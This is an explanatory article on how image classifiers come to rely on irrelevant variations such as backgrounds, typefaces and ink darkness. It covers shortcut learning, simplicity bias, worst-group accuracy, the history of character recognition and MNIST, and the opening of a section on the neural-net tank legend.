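# Backgrounds, fonts and other irrelevant variations in image recognition

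## What an irrelevant variation is and how a model comes to use it

In image recognition, a computer program answers a question about a picture, such as which animal is in a photograph, which digit is on a form, or whether an X-ray shows a disease. The correct answer for an image is its label. Images with the same label can differ in many ways. A cow may be photographed on grass or on sand, and a printed 7 may or may not have serifs. An irrelevant variation is a difference like these that should not change the answer in the task at hand.

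Recognition programs, or models, sometimes change their answer because of an irrelevant variation. A model may correctly label a cow on grass but fail to recognize the same cow on a beach. A model makes a spurious distinction when it treats two inputs differently only because of an irrelevant variation. Such distinctions are easy to overlook because a model that makes them can still score very well on the usual tests.

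Whether a variation is irrelevant depends on the task. A program that reads the text on a scanned page should ignore the typeface, while a program that identifies fonts has to detect the typeface and ignore the wording. Some cases are debatable. Seeing a bird on open water gives a naturalist some evidence about its species, and whether a model should use the same evidence depends on where it will be deployed. Someone has to decide which variations are irrelevant, and the image files don't record that decision. An attribute is a named respect in which images differ, such as typeface, and its attribute values are the forms it takes, such as serif and sans serif.

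### How developers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels. Its developers begin with a training set, a collection of images that people have already labelled. The model itself is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. Pixel values go in at one end, and a probability for each label comes out at the other. A loss function converts each output into a penalty, which is small if the model gave the correct label a high probability and large if it did not. Training is the search for weights that make the average penalty small:

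$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the loss function and $n$ the number of images. The usual search procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, calculates which slight change in each weight would lower the loss on that batch, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch.

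The formula contains images and labels, but no term that marks which differences between images are irrelevant. It is also an average over the training set, so a kind of image that makes up one per cent of the set gets one per cent of the weight.

Developers test the model on held-back images to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training images. Normally they randomly split one collection into training and test images, so both sets come from the same source and have the same make-up. Such test data is called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Once the model is in use, it may be given data with a different make-up, a difference called a distribution shift.

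### Correlated variations and missing varieties

Spurious distinctions arise in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first, the irrelevant variation is correlated with the label in the training data. For example, if most of the cows stand on grass, then grass predicts "cow". A correlation that holds in the training data but may not hold in use is called a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on one is called a shortcut. The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut", which it defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

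The other way needs no correlation. Many people write the digit 1 as a single vertical stroke, while others begin with a long upstroke. Suppose the training set contains only the single strokes. The model can then tell every 1 in the set from every 7 by checking for an angle at the top of the figure. It therefore reads a 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, treating two varieties of one class as different things. The problem is poor coverage, meaning that the data lack examples of some combinations of attribute values that matter. Inspecting the training data for suspicious correlations would find none, since an attribute that takes only one value there cannot correlate with anything.

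### A worked example with two typefaces

In an invented example, a training set holds 500 images of a printed "1" and 500 of a printed "7". Of these, 475 of the 1s and 25 of the 7s are in typeface A, and the rest are in typeface B. One decision rule, the typeface rule, ignores the digit's shape and labels every image in typeface A "1" and every image in typeface B "7". Another, the stroke rule, uses the digit's shape and is right for 92% of the images in each typeface.

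| Images | Number | Typeface rule, correct | Stroke rule, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" in typeface A | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| "1" in typeface B | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| "7" in typeface A | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| "7" in typeface B | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The typeface rule has the higher overall accuracy, even though it doesn't recognize characters. In a second test with 250 images in each of the first four rows, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level, while the stroke rule's stays at 92%.

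Each of those four rows is a group: all the images that share a label and a value of an irrelevant attribute. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size, and for that reason, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out, it gives little view of the disparities between groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

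$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\frac{c_g}{n_g}$$

where $G$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ the number of test images in group $g$ and $c_g$ the number of those that the model $f$ classifies correctly. The typeface rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the stroke rule one of 92%. The formula extends to several irrelevant attributes at once, but the number of groups multiplies. With two labels and two attributes of two values each there are already eight, and some will contain very few images.

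The gap between the two measures is large on real photographs too. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and placed them on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network had a test accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the label was hair colour and blond men were scarce, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

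These networks scored above zero on the worst group, so they were not following a pure shortcut of the kind in the table. They had also classified nearly every training image correctly, including the rare ones. A large network has enough adjustable weights to fit exceptions one by one, but this does little to help it classify new images of the same rare kind. High training accuracy on the small groups therefore doesn't show that a network will classify new images from those groups correctly.

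Choosing a model with a better overall score does not solve the problem either. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can classify a picture from a written prompt. Among models that scored within two percentage points of each other on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, worst-group accuracy differed by more than 55 points on a set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects.

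### Why a test set from the same source does not reveal the shortcut

If the developers in the invented example hold back a random fifth of their images, about 95% of the held-back 1s will be in typeface A, as in the training set, so the typeface rule will again score about 95%. The test measures whether the correlation holds in new images from the same source.

Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts using nested sets of decision rules. The widest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on held-out images from the same source, which the ordinary test is designed to catch. The rules that pass include both the shortcuts and the intended rule, and only systematically different data can separate those.

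Their demonstration used drawings of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer network learned to sort them and did well on new drawings with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training drawings equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would assume the task was to sort by shape, but nothing in the drawings favored that rule over the others.

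The fault is a little easier to detect in the two-typeface example, because 50 images contradict the typeface rule. If someone has recorded the typeface of each image, developers can find the fault even with a same-source test set by breaking the results down by group. They could also spot the problem before training with a simple measure of association between typeface and label. But a random fifth of the data contains only about five 1s in typeface B, too few for a firm estimate, and usually nobody has recorded the typeface.

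According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that models that perform equally well in training often behave differently in use, across many areas of machine learning. They call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of several equally good rules a model will learn.

### Why training tends to settle on the easier feature

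A network may prefer a shortcut that fits most of the data to a rule that fits all of it. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to several parts of the procedure. Once a network has found one simple predictor, the common loss function for classification does little to make the network keep learning. Stochastic gradient descent favours simple functions. The architecture also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

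The two-typeface table allows a rough calculation of how this works for a model that only adds up two signals, one for typeface and one for stroke shape. With the standard logistic loss, each image pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, which is 0.5 for every image before training. All 1,000 images pull towards the use of shape, with a combined force of 500. For typeface, 950 images pull one way and 50 the other, which leaves a net force of 450. If both signals were equally easy to extract, shape would start with a slight lead.

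Typeface and shape are seldom equally easy to learn. If typeface A is bold and typeface B is light, the total amount of ink on the page is almost enough to tell them apart, whereas the difference between a 1 and a 7 lies in how the strokes are arranged. If the shape signal reaches the final sum at a tenth of the strength of the typeface signal, its initial pull is 50, against 450 for typeface. Suppose that training then settles on typeface, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 to whatever answer the typeface indicates. The 950 conforming images now pull with 0.05 each and the other 50 with 0.95 each, so the total pull towards shape, before adjusting for the weaker signal, falls from 500 to 95, about a fifth of its initial value.

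In 2024, Hermann and colleagues named the two quantities in this calculation predictivity and availability. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarizes their work this way: the features that a model uses depend jointly on predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability, which is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input.

An experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, resembles the invented table. They measured how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes as well as the feature allows. In one of their artificial data sets, a single straight cut on the first coordinate classified at most 95% of the examples correctly. On each of the other coordinates the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a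 boundary needed six pieces but could classify every example correctly. The networks relied entirely on the first coordinate. They scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled that coordinate. The networks had enough data and capacity to use the other coordinates, because the same networks reached 100% after the researchers removed the first one.

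The same group also built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks based their answers entirely on the digit. Scrambling the photographs changed nothing, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

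It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary photographs, and Shah and colleagues call the wider application a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial images because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition and use it to establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far smaller than those used in practice.

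### What later theory has confirmed and qualified

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) have since proved this order of events for a deliberately simple setting in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input consists of many values, each plus or minus one. The correct label depends on whether the first two values are equal, so neither is useful alone. A third value has no effect on the correct label but agrees with it in most examples. The network picks up this third value first, and its reliance on it grows exponentially. The network soon becomes so confident on the majority of examples that they contribute little further correction, and learning of the true rule remains suppressed. As the number of input values grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule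 if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires the share of contradicting examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow, so it does not cover the invented table, where the share is fixed at 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence of the opposite result, that the network can learn the true rule given enough training. Even then, the shortcut persists in a separate part of the network.

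*When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes a reason for such late recoveries. Once the model has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce little correction, so those that contradict it gain relative influence. In the rough calculation above, the 50 exceptional images supply a twentieth of the pull towards shape at the start and half of it once the model relies on typeface. The paper claims this effect only for sufficiently capable models.

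The amount of data enters the theory through Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, who treat learning as a problem of data compression. To transmit the labels of a training set in as few bits as possible, a sender must first describe a rule and then correct the rule's errors. The best rule $p$ for $N$ examples is the one with the smallest total

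$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the description of the rule and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per example that its inaccuracy costs. With few examples the first term dominates, and a short, somewhat inaccurate rule is cheapest. With many examples accuracy pays.

In the invented example, the typeface rule is right 95% of the time, so correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per label, or 286 bits for 1,000 images. A flawless stroke rule would give a shorter total description only if the rule itself took fewer than 286 bits more to describe than the typeface rule. If the typeface agreed with the label in 99% of cases, corrections would take about 0.08 bits per label, and the developers would need about three and a half times as many images to reach 286 bits of corrections.

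According to this theory, however, more data does not always solve the problem. Beyond a second threshold in the amount of data, the shortest description may include complicated cues specific to the data's sources. These cues improve accuracy on data from the same source but fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that the networks moved from one kind of feature to the next in the predicted order. Geirhos and colleagues had already observed that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when data sets grow by orders of magnitude.

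Simplicity bias also helps a network by keeping it from adopting one of the many convoluted rules that fit only the training images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work linking the bias to good generalisation, and starts from the premise that its role differs between kinds of image task. Researchers disagree somewhat about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that networks with random weights show it before training, which would make it a property of the networks' design more than of gradient descent. If so, changing the training procedure alone may not remove it.

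### Rare varieties within a class

A model can also fail on a variety that it has hardly seen, and correlation plays no part in this. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives the example of the label "cat", which ignores colour, size and breed. Each of these divides the class into subclasses that the training procedure has no information about. Training minimises the average loss, to which a small subclass contributes little. The paper shows that, in its model of the situation, the result on the worst subclass can be arbitrarily poor compared with that of a method that minimises the worst-case loss. In the handwritten digits example, if 10 of 1,000 test images are 1s with a long upstroke (the numbers are again invented), a model that misreads all ten and nothing else still scores 99%.

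In medicine this can be dangerous. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients that did not show in the overall figures. The characteristics of the affected subsets included rarity, poor labels, subtle visual signs and spurious correlations, so the two mechanisms can occur together in real data.

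They can also replace one another. Developers who noticed the correlation in the two-typeface table could discard images until each group had 25. This would remove the shortcut, because typeface would no longer predict the label, but the model would have only 25 examples of a 1 in each typeface to learn from. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, solely because one group is more complex for the model than another.

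It is sensible to look for the different ways people write numerals before training a model to recognize them. The third English edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), gives the example of the digit 1, whose written form differs greatly from country to country. It advises developers to deliberately include the different forms in both the training and test data, even if the product specification does not mention them.

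## Typefaces and handwriting in character recognition, from the 1950s to 2019

Character readers were among the first recognition machines in commercial use. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into codes that a computer can process. David Shepard, an American engineer, built an OCR machine around 1951, and in the mid-1950s Reader's Digest installed one from his company to transfer typewritten sales reports to punched cards. Machines of that generation usually read a single typeface and could not reliably read the same letters in another.

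### Matching against stored templates

Many early reading machines worked by template matching. The machine stored a picture, or template, of each character. It laid the scanned character over each template, counted the points where the two differed, and reported the character with the fewest differences.

An invented example on a five-by-five grid of points shows what can happen when the typeface changes. The machine has templates for an upright 1 and a 7, and it scans a 1 from a slanted typeface.

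```
template "1"    template "7"    scanned "1"

  . . # . .       # # # # #       . . . # .
  . . # . .       . . . # .       . . . # .
  . . # . .       . . # . .       . . # . .
  . . # . .       . # . . .       . # . . .
  . . # . .       . # . . .       . # . . .
```

The scanned character differs from the template for 1 at eight points: four where only the template has ink and four where only the scan does. It differs from the template for 7 at four points, all in the top bar, so the machine classifies it as a 7. A person would read it as a 1 because the bar is missing, but the machine gives every point the same weight, so the eight mismatches caused by the slant count for more than the four caused by the missing bar.

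The machine fails because it has only one template per character, all in the same typeface, and so lacks other varieties, not because of a misleading correlation. An engineer could fix this case by straightening every character before matching. But serifs, stroke thickness and letter width would each need a separate correction, and someone would have to think of each one in advance. Later guidelines offer rules for doing this.

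Haraguchi, Harada and colleagues (2020), in *Character-independent font identification*, remark that template matching can often determine whether two images in different typefaces show the same letter, because letters differ from one another more than typefaces do. This is true of most pairs of letters, but the example above uses two similar letters. Similar pairs matter for a commercial reading machine, because one that misreads one digit in a hundred gets about 5% of five-digit postal codes wrong if the errors are independent.

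### Standard typefaces and readers for many typefaces

One solution was to standardise the input. The American standard typeface OCR-A dates from the 1960s. Its angular characters look odd to people, but they are distinct enough for a simple machine to tell apart. The Swiss type designer Adrian Frutiger drew OCR-B for European computer manufacturers, who wanted a machine-readable typeface that was also comfortable for people to read. Passports still carry lines of OCR-B below the holder's details.

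Printing in a standard typeface removes the variation before the page reaches the reading machine. This works only if the organization running the machine can also control how others print. A bank can choose the typeface on its payment slips, but the US Social Security Administration received wage reports that employers had typed on whatever machines they owned. In the 1960s IBM built the agency the IBM 1975, which could read many typefaces. In the mid-1970s Ray Kurzweil's company developed "omni-font" recognition for a machine that read books aloud to blind people.

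Covering more typefaces makes recognition harder, because characters that are distinct within each typeface can look the same across typefaces. A plain vertical stroke may be a capital I in one typeface, a small l in another and the digit 1 in a third. Tensmeyer, Saunders and Martinez (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Font Classification*, note that a system for a single typeface is generally more accurate than one for all typefaces. They therefore propose identifying the typeface first, then using a system specialised for it to read the text.

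### Two groups of writers and the making of MNIST

Nobody can standardise handwriting as strictly as print, so developers of handwriting readers depend on samples from many people, and how they find those people affects what the samples contain. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that their group at AT&T Bell Laboratories began with 1,200 digits from 12 writers, who were cooperative friends of the researchers. Six writers usually supplied the training data and the other six the test data. Programs soon exceeded 99% accuracy, and the group abandoned the collection as too easy. The programs had not been trained on the test writers' digits, but those writers came from the same circle as the training writers and followed the same instructions.

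A larger and more public failure followed in 1992, when the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared character readers. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organisations returned results from more than 45 systems. About half of the systems misread less than 5% of the test digits, while a person misread about 1.5%. The best system misread 1.56%, the next best 3.16% and the worst 20.72%.

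According to LeCun and colleagues, many participants had measured error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training collection, and did much worse than they expected on the official test digits. NIST then disclosed that Census Bureau field workers had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits. Of the 3,400 field workers, 2,100 had filled in and returned the form. The students, whom LeCun and colleagues call "uncooperative", had filled it in as a short exercise during a mathematics or science class.

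Whether a student or a field worker wrote a digit was not usefully correlated with which digit it was. Wagstaff (2025) explains in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that the form asked every writer for 13 examples of each digit, so knowing who wrote a digit barely helps to predict which digit it is. The systems failed because their training data lacked the students' varieties of handwriting, and testing on held-back digits from the same field workers could not reveal this.

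It is less clear which differences between the collections were responsible. Wagstaff points out that NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms. Age, care in writing and the cutting method all differed between the collections, so comparing them cannot separate the effects. In a follow-up study, Wilkinson and colleagues found signs that the students' digits were significantly harder to read than the field workers', while their letters were different but not significantly harder. They thought a more definitive study was needed.

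LeCun and colleagues responded by mixing the collections. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits in each, then added field workers' digits to bring each set to 60,000. No writer appeared in both sets. The result, MNIST ("modified NIST"), became one of the most widely used collections in machine learning. It was later used to make Colored MNIST, a test with deliberately misleading colours.

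LeCun and colleagues gave two reasons for this change. The practical reason was that a recogniser generally works best when its developers tune it to the kind of data it will be used on. The theoretical reason was that they relied on a theory for matching a model's complexity to the amount and complexity of the training data. This theory assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so they could not use all of their methods with the original split.

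The making of MNIST is an early case of finding an irrelevant variation by asking where the data came from. The gap in scores showed that something was wrong, but the explanation came from NIST's knowledge of how it had collected the forms. Mixing the collections gave the training set better coverage but removed a useful test of how well a model handles an unfamiliar group of writers. *EMNIST* (2017), a paper on a later extension of MNIST, reports that NIST had recommended using the students' characters only for testing because they were harder.

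Even after training on the mixed set, one of the group's networks misread 82 of the 10,000 digits in a commonly used test set. Some of those digits were ambiguous, but others were perfectly legible to people and written in a style with few training examples.

For about twenty years, MNIST's users could not break down their results by writer because the published files did not identify the writers. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the processing steps and matched each digit to its source. Of the 10,000 test digits, 5,001 came from students and 4,999 from only 48 Census employees, whose neat digits contributed little to the total error. Yadav and Bottou's version of a standard network misread 0.82% of the test digits. If all of those errors were on the students' digits, the error rate for that half would be about 1.6%, twice the overall rate.

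The reconstruction also revealed a variation that no user had listed. Because of a rounding error, the average MNIST digit sits half a pixel from the centre of its image. Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. The training and test digits share the displacement, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal that models depend on it. The problem is again a lack of variety, since all ten digits have the same displacement.

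### Separating the letter from its style

Collecting more varieties is one remedy. Another is to model the variation itself. Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, represented an image as the product of two influences. For text, the content is the character and the style is the typeface. In their model the $k$-th measurement of a character $c$ in a style $s$ is

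$$y_k^{sc}=\sum_i\sum_j w_{ijk}\,a_i^{s}\,b_j^{c}$$

Here the numbers $a_i^s$ describe the style and are the same for every character in it, while the numbers $b_j^c$ describe the character and are the same in every style. The weights $w_{ijk}$ determine how the two combine. The model is called bilinear because each measurement is a weighted sum of the character's numbers when the style is held fixed, and of the style's numbers when the character is held fixed.

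In the smallest possible example, style and content are one number each and the weight is 1. Let the measurement be the amount of ink, the style the thickness of the strokes, and the content their total length:

| Amount of ink | "1" (length 10) | "7" (length 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Typeface A (thickness 2) | 20 | 30 |
| Typeface B (thickness 3) | 30 | 45 |

An ink measurement of 30 fits both a 7 in typeface A and a 1 in typeface B, but the model can distinguish them if the typeface is given. If the training data lack the 7 in typeface B, the model can predict its ink measurement from the other three as $30\times 30/20=45$. Tenenbaum and Freeman used the full model in a similar way to draw the missing characters of an incomplete typeface.

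The model can even handle a new typeface. Suppose a page contains one 1 and one 7, with ink measurements of 40 and 60. If the lighter character is the 1, both measurements give a thickness of 4. Reading the lighter character as the 7 would require thicknesses of about 2.7 for the 7 and 6 for the 1, which contradicts the assumption that they share a style.

This approach can handle missing varieties, but it cannot separate character from typeface when the two are completely correlated. If the training data contained only 1s in typeface A and 7s in typeface B, the measurements would be 20 and 45. Lengths of 10 and 15 with different thicknesses would fit these measurements perfectly, but so would lengths of 10 and 22.5 with the same thickness. The data must contain enough combinations of character and typeface to tell these explanations apart.

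This kind of multiplication also captures some differences between real typefaces poorly. Averaging the pixels of a narrow A and a wide A gives two faint, overlapping As instead of one A of medium width. Tenenbaum and Freeman therefore described letter shapes by how far ink had to move from a reference position, which makes intermediate shapes more sensible.

### Using a style that neighbouring characters share

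A page of text usually has one writer or a few typefaces. In the 1990s, Henry Baird and George Nagy built a classifier for 100 typefaces that adapted to the typeface of the page it was reading by retraining itself on that page. Prateek Sarkar and Nagy (2005) put this idea into a probability model in *Style Consistent Classification of Isogenous Patterns*. "Isogenous" means that the characters have a common origin.

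If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the images in a line of text and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ a possible reading of them, their model gives the probability of the images under that reading as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)=\sum_s p(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid c_i,s)$$

where $p(s)$ is how common style $s$ is. The formula takes one style at a time, calculates how well the whole line fits it, and then adds up the results. A conventional reader averages over the styles separately for each character, as if every character might have a different writer.

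The two ways of writing 1 and 7 are an example, though the percentages here are invented. Suppose the two styles below are equally common and a reader sees a plain angle with no crossbar.

| Shape on the page | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 7s that are a plain angle | 95% | 10% |
| Share of 7s that have a crossbar | 5% | 90% |
| Share of 1s that are a plain angle | 10% | 80% |

On its own, the plain angle has an average probability of 0.525 if it is a 7 and 0.45 if it is a 1, so the best reading is 7. Suppose the character next to it is a 7 with a crossbar, which is typical of style B. The joint probability is then about 0.069 if the plain angle is also a 7 and about 0.363 if it is a 1, more than five times as high, so the best reading changes to 1.

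In a laboratory experiment on printed digits, Sarkar and Nagy's method made nearly a quarter fewer errors than reading each digit separately. The method helped more on longer lines because they contain more evidence of the style. It still needs training examples of the styles it will read, or of similar ones.

The example also shows why character recognition should not always ignore style. The same mark is a 7 from one writer and a 1 from another, so no rule based only on the mark can get both right. Style should not change the answer when the character is clear, but the style of neighbouring characters is legitimate evidence when it is ambiguous.

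Wagstaff has since made it easier to test methods of this kind. Using the recovered writer identities, she assembled 10,000 US postal codes from MNIST-style digits, each using digits from a single writer. In one of her illustrations, an ambiguous final digit could be a 5 or a 9, and a clear 9 by the same writer earlier in the code makes the 5 more likely. The best network she tested misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of the codes. All her models read each digit independently, so these figures are a baseline and do not measure how much using a shared style would help.

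### Learning to draw the standard letter

By the 2010s, convolutional networks had largely replaced hand-designed measurements, and researchers turned to text in photographs, such as shop signs and advertisements. Wang, Lian and colleagues (2019) found in *Boosting Scene Character Recognition by Learning Canonical Forms of Glyphs* that existing networks typically failed when the background or texture was noisy, or when the typeface differed greatly from those in the training images. The typeface failures are a clear case of varieties missing from the training data. Noisy backgrounds can make the strokes harder to find even when background and letter are uncorrelated.

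Their remedy gives the network an extra task during training. As well as naming the character in a photograph, the network has to redraw its glyph, or drawn shape, on a clean background in several canonical forms. These are the character's shapes in common, easily readable typefaces, which for English were Arial, Comic Sans, Courier New and Georgia.

The system has four parts. A feature extractor turns the photograph into a set of numbers, the features. A classifier uses the features to name the character. A generator takes the same features, together with a code for the desired typeface, and draws the character in that typeface. A discriminator tries to tell these drawings from real glyphs, and the generator improves by learning to fool it. Apart from the discriminator, the parts train together to minimise

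$$\lambda L_{\text{recognition}}+\lambda L_{\text{pixel}}-L_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The recognition loss penalises wrong names, and the pixel loss penalises differences between the drawings and the real glyphs. The discriminator's loss has a minus sign because the other parts are trained to increase the discriminator's errors. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

The reasoning is that the generator receives the target typeface separately, so the features only need to describe the character. With a single target typeface, some information about style could remain useful, especially if many training photographs already resemble the target. Four different targets make this harder. The results, in per cent of characters correct, separate the contributions of the various parts:

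| Model | English, ICDAR 2003 | English, IIIT5K | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (VGG16) | 84.5 | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| New network, no drawing task | 85.5 | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| Drawing in one typeface | 86.8 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Drawing in four typefaces | 87.1 | 85.6 | 89.4 |

Learning to draw helps on all three collections, by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points in total. Going from one typeface to four, the most direct test of whether the features are independent of typeface, adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On the ICDAR 2003 test set, 0.3 points is about 16 of 5,379 characters. The loss function rewards features for containing the character's shape but does not directly penalise them for retaining the original typeface. The evidence that the drawing task helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the features are independent of typeface.

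A cleaner way to study typefaces is to generate every combination of character and typeface. *Hangul Fonts Dataset* (Livezey, Hwang and Bouchard, 2019) does this for Korean, which is written in square blocks of letters, one for each syllable. The 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 options for the ending, including none, make 11,172 possible blocks. The dataset contains every block in 35 typefaces, or 391,020 images. The researchers used 25 typefaces for training, five for validation and five for testing.

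Since every block occurs in every typeface, the typeface cannot predict the label, and any loss of accuracy on the held-out typefaces must come from the typefaces being unfamiliar. Researchers can also use the collection to track what a network discards. Livezey and colleagues trained networks to name the initial consonant, a task to which the vowel was irrelevant. A clustering method could recover information about the vowel from the early layers but not from the last ones, so the networks apparently discarded it along the way.

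### When the style is the label

Haraguchi and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two different capital letters came from the same typeface, which made the letters the irrelevant variation. Their training data contained every pair of different letters in every training typeface, so the network could not infer the answer from which letters were in a pair. The network was correct for 92.27% of pairs from typefaces it had not seen in training. It had the most difficulty with pairs that included an I, which has few features to compare.

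Tensmeyer and colleagues trained networks to recognise 12 scripts, or styles of handwriting, in medieval Latin manuscripts. Specialists define these scripts by the shapes of the letters. The team used 2,000 page images for training and 1,000 for testing. Each network classified many small patches of a page and averaged the results.

To test whether the darkness of the text also influenced the answer, the researchers took 30 patches from each script and made 100 versions of each patch. They darkened the ink step by step to completely black in 50 versions and faded it into the background in the other 50. The letter shapes stayed the same, except that they became invisible at the faintest end. For most scripts, small changes had little effect, but larger ones sharply reduced accuracy. One script, Caroline, was robust to both darkening and fading.

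Both mechanisms can be present at once, as they were for the script called Uncial. Its training pages had unusually light ink, with an average brightness of 130 on a scale where black is 0, compared with about 50 for the other scripts, so light ink correlated with the label "Uncial". But the network made more errors both when the researchers darkened Uncial text and when they lightened it. A simple shortcut from light ink to "Uncial" would not explain the errors on lightened text. Missing varieties also played a part, because the training pages included Uncial only within a narrow range of darkness.

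To supply the missing varieties during training, the program randomly chose either the ink or the background each time the network received an image, and made that part lighter or darker by a random amount. This worked better than changing the brightness of the whole image, which largely preserves the contrast between ink and parchment. Together with other improvements, this method raised the best accuracy on the test pages to 86.6%, compared with 83.9% for the winner of a 2016 competition on the same collection.

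Line spacing also affected classification. The researchers cut lines of text out of two pages per script and placed them at different distances on the original backgrounds. Most pages were easiest to classify with a gap of 20 pixels, and only the script Praegothica was completely unaffected. For five of the 12 scripts, spacing affected the two pages very differently. This suggests gaps in the training data more than a consistent link between spacing and script, but two pages per script are too few to be sure. Tensmeyer and colleagues proposed varying the spacing during training but did not test this.

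Their clearest evidence of correlation with the label came from training a network to recognise the 12 scripts using only parts of the page with no text in the script, such as decorations, empty parchment and library annotations. The network identified the script of 21.5% of the test pages, while guessing would give 8.3%. For Praegothica, whose pages often have large decorated figures, it was correct on 48.8%. Removing patches with no text in the script from the ordinary training set raised accuracy from 74.4% to 77.4%.

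## Cases in which a model recognised the background, from the 1960s to 2021

The best-known case of a model that recognised the background probably never happened. In the usual telling, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to find tanks among trees, using photographs of woods with and without tanks. The network correctly sorts the photographs they held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new set. Someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the others in another, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

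### The tank story and where it came from

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions of the story from 1992 onwards. They disagree about almost everything, including which pictures had the sunshine:

| Teller | What the network had to tell apart | What it used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sun with tanks, cloud without |
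| Neil Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Cloud with tanks, sun without |
| Lecture at Rice University, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clean and blurry photographs |
| N. Katherine Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds |
| Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Film developed differently |
| Blay Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Shadows in the morning and the afternoon |

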